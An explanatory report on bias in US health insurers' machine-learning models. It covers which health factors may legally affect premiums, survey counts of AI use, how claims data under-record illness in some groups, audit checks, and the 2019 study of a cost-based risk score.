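# Bias and fairness in health insurers' data and machine-learning models

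## What health insurers' models decide and what may affect a premium

Health insurers use statistical models to predict what their members will cost, identify members who need extra care, and flag bills that look wrong. Many of these are machine-learning models, which derive their prediction rules from past records instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers and regulators who study bias in these models ask whether the mistakes and effects fall more heavily on some groups, for instance by race, sex or disability, and which of those differences are unfair or illegal.

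The health information an insurer may use in a prediction depends largely on what the prediction is for. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, an insurer may not charge more for an ordinary individual policy because the buyer has diabetes, but it may use the diagnosis to decide whether a nurse calls her.

### From a member's records to a decision

When a hypothetical 52-year-old woman with diabetes enrols in a health plan, the insurer records her date of birth, sex, address, plan and any relatives on the policy. When she visits a clinic, the clinic sends the insurer an electronic query to confirm her cover. For some treatments, it must also request approval in advance (prior authorization). It then sends the bill, or claim. DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025) defines these standard messages. Over the years, they accumulate into claims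 data, which include diagnosis codes, procedures, drugs, dates and amounts paid.

The insurer's analysts summarize all this in one row per member, with columns such as age, number of hospital stays and whether a diabetes code appears. To train a model, they use rows from an earlier year, for members whose bills over the following twelve months are already known. The label is the outcome the model is trained to predict, here each member's cost over those twelve months. The training program adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as it can. Given the woman's current row, the trained model predicts her cost for the next twelve months, say $14,000.

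That number has no effect until somebody attaches a rule to it, such as "call the 500 members with the highest predicted cost". For example, one insurer told the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators set common standards, that it predicts which members will have events such as a suicide attempt or uncontrolled diabetes. Care managers then contact the members at high risk, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

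Race is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently based on it. The insurer in this example has no column for race, but it has the woman's address. Because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, her ZIP code can act as a proxy for race, a variable that stands in for another by design or by accident. Deleting the race column therefore may not remove the influence of race on the prediction.

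"Bias" can mean several things here. If the model predicts $14,000 and the woman's care costs $17,000, that is a statistical error. Every model makes such errors, and they do little systematic harm if the predictions are too high about as often as too low. If the predictions are right on average for white members but $1,000 too low on average for Black members, the error is unequal between groups, and a care programme that admits people by predicted cost will pass over Black members it should have admitted. *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* (Ho, Ali and Caals, 2020) cites a related fault in an algorithm widely used at the time. Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same risk score, so the score understated Black patients' illness.

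Whether a difference is unjust is a moral or legal judgement that error rates cannot settle. US law would stop an insurer from charging women in their late twenties more than men of the same age for an individual policy, even if the insurer predicted quite accurately that the women would cost more. Ho and colleagues point out that unfair discrimination can also arise unintentionally, when defective models, selection bias or inaccurate data produce price differences that do not match differences in expected loss and expenses. They add that the law may bar a public insurer from distinguishing by race, however strong the statistical link with cost (the "actuarial justification").

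### What insurers use the models for

The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) lists ways health insurers use models. Insurers forecast high-cost claims and the prevalence of chronic disease, and use these forecasts in pricing. Care-management models look for high-risk members, predict hospital readmissions and flag people to contact about missed screenings. Fraud models search for unusual billing patterns and can now write case summaries for investigators.

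Claims review is the most disputed use, because an error can leave a patient without a treatment. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that check whether a patient meets the requirements for prior authorization, then draft a recommendation and the accompanying letter. Insurers also use such tools on claims submitted after treatment.

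Risk adjustment, which is less visible to members, compensates insurers for enrolling people who are expected to cost more. If the formula sets these payments too low for some kind of patient, those patients become unprofitable. Marketing models help an insurer choose who sees an advertisement or receives a call. They can affect who joins a plan, even though they involve no premium or medical decision.

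### Where health can still affect the price

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 health reform law, bars insurers from varying premiums with a person's health in individual and small-group plans, a form of community rating. *Market Rating Reforms*, a summary from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, lists the four factors that insurers have been allowed to use since 2014. The regulation, *Fair health insurance premiums* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the details.

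- Age: among adults of 21 and over, the highest premium may be at most three times the lowest for the same plan. Insurers follow a uniform age curve, which the state sets or, failing that, the federal government.
- Tobacco: a user may pay up to 1.5 times as much as a non-user. Only use that averages four or more times a week within the past six months counts, and religious or ceremonial use does not.
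- Area: the state draws rating areas from counties, three-digit ZIP codes or metropolitan areas, and all insurers in the market use the same map.
- Family size: the insurer adds up the premiums of the individual members, counting no more than the three oldest children under 21.

Insurers may not vary the rate for a given plan by any other factor, including sex, diagnoses, past claims, occupation and shopping habits. The age and tobacco limits multiply, so within one area a 64-year-old tobacco user can pay at most 4.5 times what a 21-year-old non-user pays. States may set tighter limits. "Grandfathered" plans, which date from before the law and have changed little since, are exempt.

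Under the ACA, an insurer cannot legally use machine learning to give the diabetic woman her own price, but machine learning can influence the general level of premiums that everyone pays. The NAIC survey answers are consistent with this. Of 76 insurers in the individual market, 17 were using, planning or exploring AI to estimate trends in the cost and use of care, and 13 for risk adjustment analysis. Only three named geography, two named age and one named tobacco.

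The ACA's limits on rating factors do not apply to larger employers' plans unless a state lets large-group plans sell through its public insurance exchange. Insurers can use experience rating, which sets the group's premium partly from its own past claims. The Department of Labor's *Your Genetic Information and Your Health Plan Know The Protections Against Discrimination* explains that an employee's diagnosed disease may raise the premium for the whole group, but the plan may not charge that employee more than similar colleagues because of any health factor. The diabetic woman's illness can therefore raise what her employer pays for everyone in the plan.

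Some employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying health insurance, and take out stop-loss insurance, which reimburses them when claims pass a threshold. Level-funded plans offer smaller firms this arrangement for a fixed monthly payment that covers expected claims, administration and the stop-loss premium. The statute, as PolicyRisk reproduces it, limits what an issuer may charge for health insurance "offered in the individual or small group market". Stop-loss insurance covers the employer instead of the worker, and an insurer can generally price it on the expected claims of that employer's workforce.

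In the small-group market, a marketing model can matter as much to premiums as a pricing model. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' summary of the NAIC results, reports that 18 small-group insurers were using, planning or exploring AI to find candidates for self-funding and stop-loss arrangements. If such a model mostly selects firms with healthy workers, those firms leave the community-rated pool and premiums rise for the firms that stay. Regulators did not ask in the survey whether this happens.

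Individual buyers who apply for a short-term plan still go through medical underwriting, in which the insurer examines a person's health before deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. These plans began as a stopgap between other policies, and the ACA's consumer protections do not apply to them. They are on sale in 36 states and can deny or restrict cover for pre-existing conditions, according to KFF's *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans in 2026* (2026). BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that insurers may reject applicants with health problems in most of the states that allow the plans.

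The maximum length of short-term health plans is unsettled. A 2024 federal rule limited them to four months. In August 2025, the responsible departments announced that they would not prioritize enforcing the rule's definition of these plans while they rewrote it, the American Hospital Association reported in *Federal agencies signal a shift in enforcement of short-term health insurance rules* (2025). BenefitsPRO took this to mean that policies of up to 36 months could return. The departments told a Texas court that they planned to propose a longer limit in summer 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Agencies Target Summer 2026 for Short-Term Health Plans Rule* (2025).

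Older people may be the largest group exposed to medical underwriting, through Medigap. This private insurance covers the share of costs that Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people, leaves to the patient. Medigap had 12.9 million policyholders in 2024 (Freed, Issaka and colleagues, 2026, *Medigap Guaranteed Issue Requirements*). For six months after people aged 65 or over first enrol in Medicare Part B, the part that pays for doctors, insurers must accept them and may not charge them more for poor health. The protection applies again after certain events, including a return to traditional Medicare within a year of first trying Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative.

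Outside those windows, federal law lets a Medigap insurer refuse applicants or charge them more because of their health. Freed and colleagues estimate that 74% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, or 20.9 million people, have a condition that could lead to a denial. A recent hospital stay can be enough, as can a test that a doctor has recommended but that has not yet been done. Medical and claims records can show both. Four states (Connecticut, Massachusetts, Maine and New York) require insurers to accept people aged 65 and over, either during an annual window or all year round, and another four have narrower extensions. Minnesota's, which took effect in August 2026, gives people aged 65 to 70 one extra chance to buy, at a surcharge that starts at 15%.

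### Genetic information

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers from using genetic information in underwriting, even where they may use other health information. The Department of Labor explains that, for employers' plans, insurers may not base a group's premium on genetic information or collect it before enrolment or for underwriting, and they generally may not request or require a genetic test. Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, lists similar bans on using genetic information in eligibility and premium decisions for individual policies and Medigap.

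The definition covers more than a person's own test results. It also includes relatives' test results, relatives' diseases, and any request for or receipt of genetic services such as counselling. It excludes age, sex, and any disease that a doctor has diagnosed, or could diagnose, in the person from signs and symptoms.

Claims data can contain genetic information, which complicates building a pricing model on it. A bill for genetic counselling is genetic information. So is a mother's breast cancer when the model uses it to predict her daughter's costs, and a family policy puts both women's claims in the same file. According to the Department of Labor, a group plan may take account of the mother's diagnosed cancer as her own illness, but may not raise the group's premium further by treating it as information about other members. An automatic search for useful variables could easily build the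 link between the mother's cancer and her daughter's costs into the model without anyone noticing.

The ban on requesting genetic tests has exceptions. For example, if a plan normally pays for mammograms from age 40 but covers them from 30 for women at high risk, it may ask a younger woman for the minimum genetic evidence it needs to pay the claim. The plan may therefore use her test result to decide whether to pay, but not to set a premium.

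### How many insurers use these models

The best public count comes from the NAIC survey. Sixteen states conducted it under their legal authority to examine insurers' conduct, sending it out at the end of October 2024 with answers due by January 22, 2025. They required answers from companies that had more than $250 million in health premiums nationwide in 2023 and did business in one of the states, or that held a significant share of a surveyed market there. Ninety-three companies responded. The results are self-reported and describe large insurers.

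NAIC defined AI broadly enough to include generalized linear models, an extended form of ordinary regression that became the basis of many insurance rating plans in the 1990s, though it excluded fixed scorecards and points tables. A company could therefore count as an AI user without using anything that most people would now call AI. The broad definition probably has only a modest effect on the headline figure. Humphreys reports that 68 of the 76 individual-market insurers used generalized linear models in less than a quarter of their business, and that the most common named technique was the ensemble, which combines many simple models into one.

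Of the 93 companies, 78 (84%) said they were using AI. Another three planned to use it and five were exploring it, which brings the total to 86 (92%). Both percentages circulate, and the second is easily confused with a separate figure from NAIC (2025), which announced that nearly 92% of insurers had principles for governing AI.

Humphreys presents the shares for particular uses as percentages of implemented models, but the counts in the full report show that they are percentages of the companies that had or planned a use in that area. For pricing, 22 of the 93 companies had something in production and 34 answered "not applicable", so the published 37% is 22 out of 59. The last column below divides by all 93 companies instead.

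| Area of use | Companies with AI in production | Published share | Share of all 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic operations, such as contracts with doctors | 52 | 79% | 56% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 70% | 45% |
| Fraud detection | 42 | 70% | 45% |
| Sales and marketing | 37 | 70% | 40% |
| Data processing | 35 | 60% | 38% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 62% | 33% |
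| Risk adjustment | 29 | 50% | 31% |
| Product pricing and plan design | 22 | 37% | 24% |
| Risk management, such as wellness schemes | 21 | 41% | 23% |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 29% | 19% |

Even these counts are rough. The table lists 18 companies using AI for prior authorization, but elsewhere in the same survey 29 insurers in the individual market alone reported a system in production that reviews requests for approval, and four reported one that reviews requests for denial. Mello and colleagues report different figures from the survey, with 37% for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication and 56% for utilization management. A difference of ten points between two rows is therefore weak evidence for an argument.

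According to Humphreys, no company had put AI into production to calculate rating factors, so at least part of the 22 in the pricing row must come from plan design, where eight individual-market insurers had working systems. The survey covered only comprehensive medical and student plans. It left out short-term insurance, Medigap and the plans that insurers administer for self-funded employers, so it doesn't show how AI is used in several areas where health can still determine who gets cover or what it costs.

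Newer figures come from much weaker samples. DataSpring found that nearly 60% of medical plans reported using AI in summer 2025. AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care, Led by Administrative Processes* (2026) repeats that figure. DataSpring's breakdown by task gives 77.8% for prior authorization requests and 66.7% for fraud detection, but every percentage for medical plans is a multiple of one ninth, so the figures may come from as few as nine plans. In the most recent survey, from summer 2026, the payment company Cotiviti and the news site MedCity News questioned 70 executives, only about 30 of whom worked for health plans. Rosanes reports in *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* that 97% of the health plan executives said their organizations were piloting or using AI, and 37% called it a core part of the business. The 97% includes pilots, so it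 is more comparable to the NAIC's 92% than to its 84%. Adoption may well have grown since January 2025, but these surveys can't be used to measure by how much.

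## How claims and enrolment records misstate illness

An insurer's model usually gets its information about illness from claims. For an illness to appear on a claim, a person must have cover, seek care and reach a clinician, who must then diagnose the illness and enter its code. If any of these steps is missed, a person with diabetes, for example, has a zero in the diabetes column, just as a healthy member does.

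### Gaps in cover

In 2025, 21.9% of Hispanic adults aged 18 to 64 lacked health insurance, compared with 11.3% of Black, 8.5% of white and 4.9% of Asian adults, according to CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026). The rate was 18.1% in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 9.0% in states that had.

People without insurance do not appear in an insurer's files, so no model scores them. When they enrol, models must score them without a claims history. *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026) reports a Commonwealth Fund survey in which 11% of working-age adults were uninsured and another 12% had a gap in cover during the year. *Uninsured rates are rising in the U.S., and underinsurance is common* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) puts the uninsured rate among low-income adults at 17%. Short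 histories may become more common, since changes to Medicaid could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate reported by Fortune (2026).

Researchers often exclude people with short enrolment histories. *Influence of area-level social vulnerability on all-cause pneumonia incidence* explains that gaps and short enrolment leave less time for a disease to show up in the data. That study required a year of continuous enrolment in Medicare but only six months in Medicaid, where eligibility changes more often.

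Rules that require a minimum period of enrolment can exclude many people. Mattke, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, required cover in at least 33 of 36 months, which excluded 13.2% of older Medicare members. In Massachusetts, only 60.3% of the Medicaid members in *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* were enrolled for all of 2019, so a full-year rule would have excluded about two in five. An insurer that trains a model on long-standing members will still use it on new members, whose records contain more zeros.

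### Care that people put off or cannot reach

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared survey answers with clinicians' electronic health records for 134,513 volunteers in All of Us, a US research programme. In the previous year, 42.9% had had trouble affording care and 34.6% had delayed it. People with these problems were more often Black, Hispanic, female and young. For 29 of 37 conditions, their records were more likely than other volunteers' to lack an illness they reported. Among people who reported hypertension, it was missing from the records of 47% of those with access problems and 41% of those without.

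Both percentages are high partly because the records came only from participating clinics, while claims include bills from any clinic the insurer covers. Poor access also had a modest effect, lowering the chance that a reported illness appeared in the record by about one percentage point across all the conditions, or two when the researchers looked only at the previous year.

The evidence on dementia shows larger differences. Qian, Li and Chen (2026), in *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, searched the Medicare claims of 3,429 people whom a national survey had classed as having dementia. They counted a diagnosis as timely if it appeared between three years before and one year after the interview that first indicated dementia. Timely diagnoses appeared for 55.7% of white, 49.1% of Black and 46.1% of Hispanic people. Among those with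 a late diagnosis, the average delay was 37 months for white people, 44 for Black people and 55 for Hispanic people.

Schooling accounted for the largest part of these gaps, about 48% of the Black-white gap and 62% of the Hispanic-white gap. The number of physicians' offices nearby accounted for roughly a tenth of each. The shares for different causes overlap and add up to more than 100%. The study's counts imply that 48% of people in the areas with the fewest physicians' offices had a timely diagnosis, compared with 59% in the areas with the most. This comparison is only a rough guide to rural disadvantage, since poor city districts can also have few doctors.

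People in the study with a timely diagnosis had more limitations in daily activities than the rest, 2.3 on average against 1.8, perhaps because doctors and relatives notice severe impairment sooner. This finding does not support the idea that disability always hides illness.

### Illness that nobody diagnoses

UK Biobank, a British research cohort, took blood from participants when they joined between 2006 and 2010, so its data can reveal illness in people whom no doctor had thought to test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those test results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The records showed no diagnosis or relevant prescription for 19% of participants with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia. Five years later, 81% of the initially unrecorded diabetes cases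 were on record, but only 55% of the kidney cases and 31% of the anaemia cases were.

Disadvantaged groups did not always fare worse. For anaemia, the five-year figure was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Severity did not explain either difference. For diabetes, non-white participants were diagnosed more slowly, but this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. These numbers may not apply to American insurers, because UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the British population, and Britain's health service differs greatly from American insurance. Still, because the direction of the error varied between diseases, an auditor has to measure it separately for each one.

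Even a group with a high recorded rate of an illness can have many unrecorded cases. In Medicare data for 2017 to 2019, Mattke and colleagues found dementia codes for 12.2% of Black members and 9.3% of white members. They had expected 17.5% and 6.8%, based on a survey with cognitive tests. The ratio of recorded to expected cases was therefore 0.70 for Black members and 1.37 for white members. A model trained on these codes would correctly predict a higher dementia rate among Black members, but it would put that rate at 1.3 times the white rate instead of 2.6 times. The pattern by income was similar, with a ratio of 0.86 for people who also had Medicaid and 1.24 for those with Medicare alone.

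The size of the racial gap is less certain than its direction, because the expected rates depend on how researchers classify dementia from survey answers. Qian and colleagues used a different method because they considered it more accurate across racial groups. They still found a gap, but they measured the timing of diagnoses, not the number.

### Codes, payment and denied claims

Clinicians enter diagnosis codes to get paid, and *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that facilities have incentives both to under-report and to over-report. Risk adjustment creates one such incentive, since an insurer may receive more money for a member with a recorded illness. In Medicare Advantage, a dementia diagnosis counts towards the payment, and many plans send clinicians to members' homes, where they find new diagnoses. Mattke and colleagues nevertheless found slightly less recorded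 dementia, relative to expectation, in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare (1.03 against 1.17). An auditor therefore cannot infer the size or even the direction of the error from the incentive alone.

The analyst's rule for counting codes also changes the result. Mattke and colleagues ignored vague codes and required two claims on separate days, which gave a dementia rate of 9.5%, whereas a standard rule would have given 10.6%. For type 2 diabetes, *Diabetes diagnosis and management among insured adults across metropolitan areas* cites rules that find from 57% to 95.6% of true cases, and only 54% to 80% of the people they flag have the disease. A rule that requires two claims is likely to miss more people who rarely see a doctor.

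Insurers also reject some claims after the visit. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) followed 1.5 million privately insured patients from 2017 to 2020. Insurers denied 2.11% of preventive claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. The denial rate was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients. Adjusting for area, insurer and type of service reduced the differences by income and race but did not eliminate them. The researchers suggest that language barriers may contribute, but they had data only on income, education and race or ethnicity.

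Diabetes screening had the highest denial rate of any service, 3.06%, and about half of those denials came from billing errors. Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of all denied claims. An analyst who keeps only paid claims will lose the diagnosis codes on the unpaid ones. Still, denial rates of 1% to 3% are small compared with the share of illness that is never diagnosed. Denials may do more damage later, if an unexpected bill (the median unpaid amount was $385) discourages the patient from coming back.

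### What Gervasi and colleagues' guide covers, and what came later

Gervasi, Chen and colleagues (2022) described in *The Potential For Bias In Machine Learning* how such faults enter three kinds of models that insurers use. The team came from the insurer Independence Blue Cross, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley.

The first kind predicts who will develop a chronic disease. Bias can enter with the choice of disease, before anyone looks at data. HealthITAnalytics' *Audits, Diversifying Data Can Help Payers Address Machine Learning Biases* quotes the guide's observation that insurers less often build models for diseases that mostly affect small or minority groups, such as sickle cell anaemia, or for diseases without an intervention they can easily offer to many people. Accuracy tests can't reveal this bias because there is no model to test.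 When insurers do build a model, it has less data on people who seek less care, and clinicians' prejudices can affect what the records contain.

Models of avoidable hospitalization have a related problem, because barriers to care affect who is in the data and who reaches a hospital. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, made the same criticism of four widely used models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days. Readmission measures use of care, which depends on insurance and local resources as well as need. None of the validation studies they found for the four models compared performance for Black and white patients.

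Insurers typically predict medication adherence as the proportion of days in a year on which a member has the medicine available, with a target above 80%. Fierce Healthcare's *Health insurers may be using biased machine learning models* summarizes the guide's concern that doctors prescribe some drugs, including antidepressants and diabetes medicines, less often to minority patients even when the evidence supports their use. Patients who have no prescription, or who could not afford the first packet, have no days to count. The Medicare adherence measures in *Exploring racial and ethnic disparities in medication adherence* include only people who filled a prescription at least twice, so they exclude these patients, whose access to medicine is worst.

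The guide recommends adding information on housing, transport, education and access to food, so that models rely less on past use of care. Some of this information comes from outside suppliers and has errors of its own. The guide also proposes audits in which an insurer compares each group's share of outreach with its share of the population, compares error rates between groups, and checks whether a member's prediction would change if only her group changed. The outreach comparison can mislead because a group with more illness should receive more than its share. The accuracy of the error rates depends on the quality of the outcome data used to calculate them.

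Zink and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the guide, later trained a model on health records to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes over two years. It identified 66.4% of new cases among people with good access to care, but 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. A standard measure of how well the model ranked people by risk showed no significant difference between the groups, so an audit that used only that measure would have missed the gap. When the researchers added illnesses that patients reported themselves, the share identified among people who had trouble affording care rose to 69.4%. All these figures count only cases that a clinician eventually recorded.

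Jeong and colleagues avoided that limitation because they had the blood tests. They trained models to select the 10% of people without a diagnosis who would be most useful to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer diabetes cases than models trained on the blood results, 23% fewer kidney cases and 29% fewer anaemia cases. For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. Training on blood results raised the share of their cases that the model found from 32% to 89%. But it also raised the share of non-white participants without a diagnosis who were selected for testing from 26% to 74%, and only about 3% of those the model selected had a result in the diabetes range.

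### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has two groups of 10,000 members, and 12% of each group have diabetes. The claims include a diabetes code for 80% of those cases in group A and 60% in group B. For simplicity, nobody without diabetes has a code, and the model finds four out of five coded cases and none of the uncoded ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members with diabetes | 1,200 | 1,200 |
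| Cases with a code | 960 | 720 |
| Recorded rate | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Coded cases the model finds | 768 | 576 |
| Share of coded cases found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all cases found | 64% | 48% |

The model learns to predict a 25% lower risk for group B, because 7.2 divided by 9.6 is 0.75. The insurer then tests it on claims from members who were not in the training data. Those claims have the same gaps, so the recorded rates are again 9.6% and 7.2%, and the predictions look perfectly calibrated. The error rates also look fair, since the model identifies 80% of coded cases in each group. The fault is visible only in the last row, which nobody can calculate from claims. Making the model more accurate on the same claims would only make it reproduce the 25% gap more closely.

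More claims data would not help either. Group B's recorded rate of 7.2% could come from a true rate of 12% with 60% of cases recorded, or from a true rate of 9% with 80% recorded. The two situations call for different responses, but the claims would be the same in both.

How much the fault harms group B depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on medical images that relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the images gave only weak clues to group membership, but it fell further for the mislabelled group as the clues became stronger. In the insurance example, a model with no such clues would predict the average, 8.4%, for both groups and so underestimate both equally. But an insurer's model will often have clues such as ZIP codes and numbers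 of visits.

### Checks an auditor can run

The most informative check is to give a blood test to a random sample of members, whether or not a doctor would have ordered one. If the auditor tested 1,000 people from each group in the example, about 120 in each would have diabetes, and about 96 of those in group A and 72 in group B would have a code for it. The auditor should repeat abnormal tests, because a single result is not a diagnosis and some people's results return to normal.

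Laboratory results from ordinary care are cheaper but can be badly misleading, because doctors choose whom to test. Among UK Biobank participants with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 99% of those whose doctor had tested them in the previous year already had diabetes on their record, compared with 39% of those not tested. An auditor who saw only the tested group would conclude that the records were almost complete.

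A survey can find members who know they have an illness that is missing from their claims, perhaps because a previous insurer paid for the diagnosis. It cannot find undiagnosed illness, and people may not mention conditions that carry a stigma. Zink and colleagues found, for example, that drug use disorder was more common in the records than in patients' own answers. In *Identifying diabetics in Medicare claims and survey data*, Sakshaug, Weir and Nicholas (2014) combined sources by comparing Medicare claims with survey answers about diabetes and using blood tests from 2,028 people to resolve disagreements.

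Medical records can reveal a diagnosis that a doctor wrote down but did not bill, or an abnormal result that led to no diagnosis. How much they reveal varies by disease. Among UK Biobank participants whose condition was never coded, family doctors' files contained an abnormal result for 70% of those with kidney disease but only 26% of those with diabetes. Medical records cannot reveal illness in members who never saw a doctor.

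Wang and colleagues' checklist includes checking whether information is missing more often in one group and whether the outcome has the same meaning across groups. Counting blanks by group works for fields that everyone should have, such as an address, but not for diagnoses, because an unrecorded illness appears as a zero. Race is often blank, and more than 40% of the people in the Massachusetts study had no known race or ethnicity. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, a study of Medicaid in three states, excluded 84,645 Hispanic enrollees, as well as Asian and Native American enrollees, because of poor coding and small samples. An auditor with such data may be unable to check the groups that are most likely to have gaps in cover.

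To estimate how much illness a short enrolment record misses, the auditor can take members with three years of data and calculate each group's diabetes rate twice, once from the latest twelve months and once from all three years. If the rate rises more for group B, a short history understates its illness more. Using the same people for both calculations is better because members who stay for three years may differ from those who leave. For the same reason, the result may not apply to newcomers. The check also misses illness that stays undiagnosed for all three years. In Qian and colleagues' study, late dementia diagnoses among Hispanic people took longer than that, at 55 months on average.

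Scoring a model against later diagnoses can favour one that is worse at identifying people who are already ill. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models trained on four different labels. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia. For diabetes, which British doctors recorded quickly and almost completely, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood test.

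## Choosing what the model predicts: cost or illness

Many insurers run care programmes, which give extra help, such as regular calls from a nurse, to members with complicated health needs. To find those members with a model, an insurer has to choose a label, the outcome the model predicts, and the easiest one to get from claims is next year's cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called cost "a very efficient way" to summarize a person's needs, since many datasets contain it and it needs no cleaning. But cost also depends on how much care people manage to get, which differs between groups.

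### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about illness

Suppose members of group A have $3,000 in medical bills for each chronic condition, while members of group B, who see doctors less often, have $2,000. A model could predict everyone's cost perfectly without data on group membership, because past bills already reflect the difference. Even with perfect predictions, if a care programme admits everyone predicted to cost at least $12,000, members of group A qualify with four conditions, while members of group B need six. Someone in group B with five conditions is therefore left out, while someone in group A with four gets in.

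A model is calibrated if people's average outcome matches what it predicted for them, so that members with a prediction of $12,000 do cost $12,000 on average. To compare two groups, an auditor takes people with the same score and checks whether their average outcomes are the same. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, write this condition as

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

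where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome, E means the average, and W and B stand for white and Black patients. The auditor chooses Y. In the example, the two sides are equal when Y is cost ($12,000 and $12,000) and unequal when Y is the number of conditions (four and six). As long as equally ill members of two groups generate different costs, a score that is accurate about cost in both groups will be misleading about illness.

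An audit that compares predictions only with the label can't detect this. For example, *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of Medicaid patients, compared predicted with observed costs for each racial group, as well as how often the models correctly classified people who did and did not have acute care visits. These are sensible tests of whether a model predicts costs and visits equally well for everyone, but they don't show whether costs and visits reflect illness equally well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a badly measured label is harder to detect than other kinds.

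### The 2019 study of a commercial tool

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial model works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later health records. According to Government Technology, the tool was Impact Pro, developed by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for care programmes. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

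The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare. The tool used a year of claims data, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

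The scores looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. These measurements came from ordinary care, in which doctors decide whom to test, so the exact size of the differences is less certain than their direction.

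The explanation was that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 with the specific conditions held constant. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had more conditions (1.9 against 1.2). Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that it may come from barriers such as transport and work, mistrust, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

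To estimate how much this affected admission to the programme, they simulated admission without the gap in illness. Where a white patient above the 97th percentile was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the bias but does not forecast what a better model would achieve, because the simulation only replaced white patients with Black ones and used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions.

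### What happened when the researchers changed the label

The same team then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted total cost, another "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

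| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. It predicted total cost less well, since the selected patients accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, but their share of avoidable costs was almost the same, at 18.2% instead of 18.7%. An insurer that runs a care programme to prevent hospital stays would therefore have lost very little by predicting illness, and it would have gained by predicting avoidable cost.

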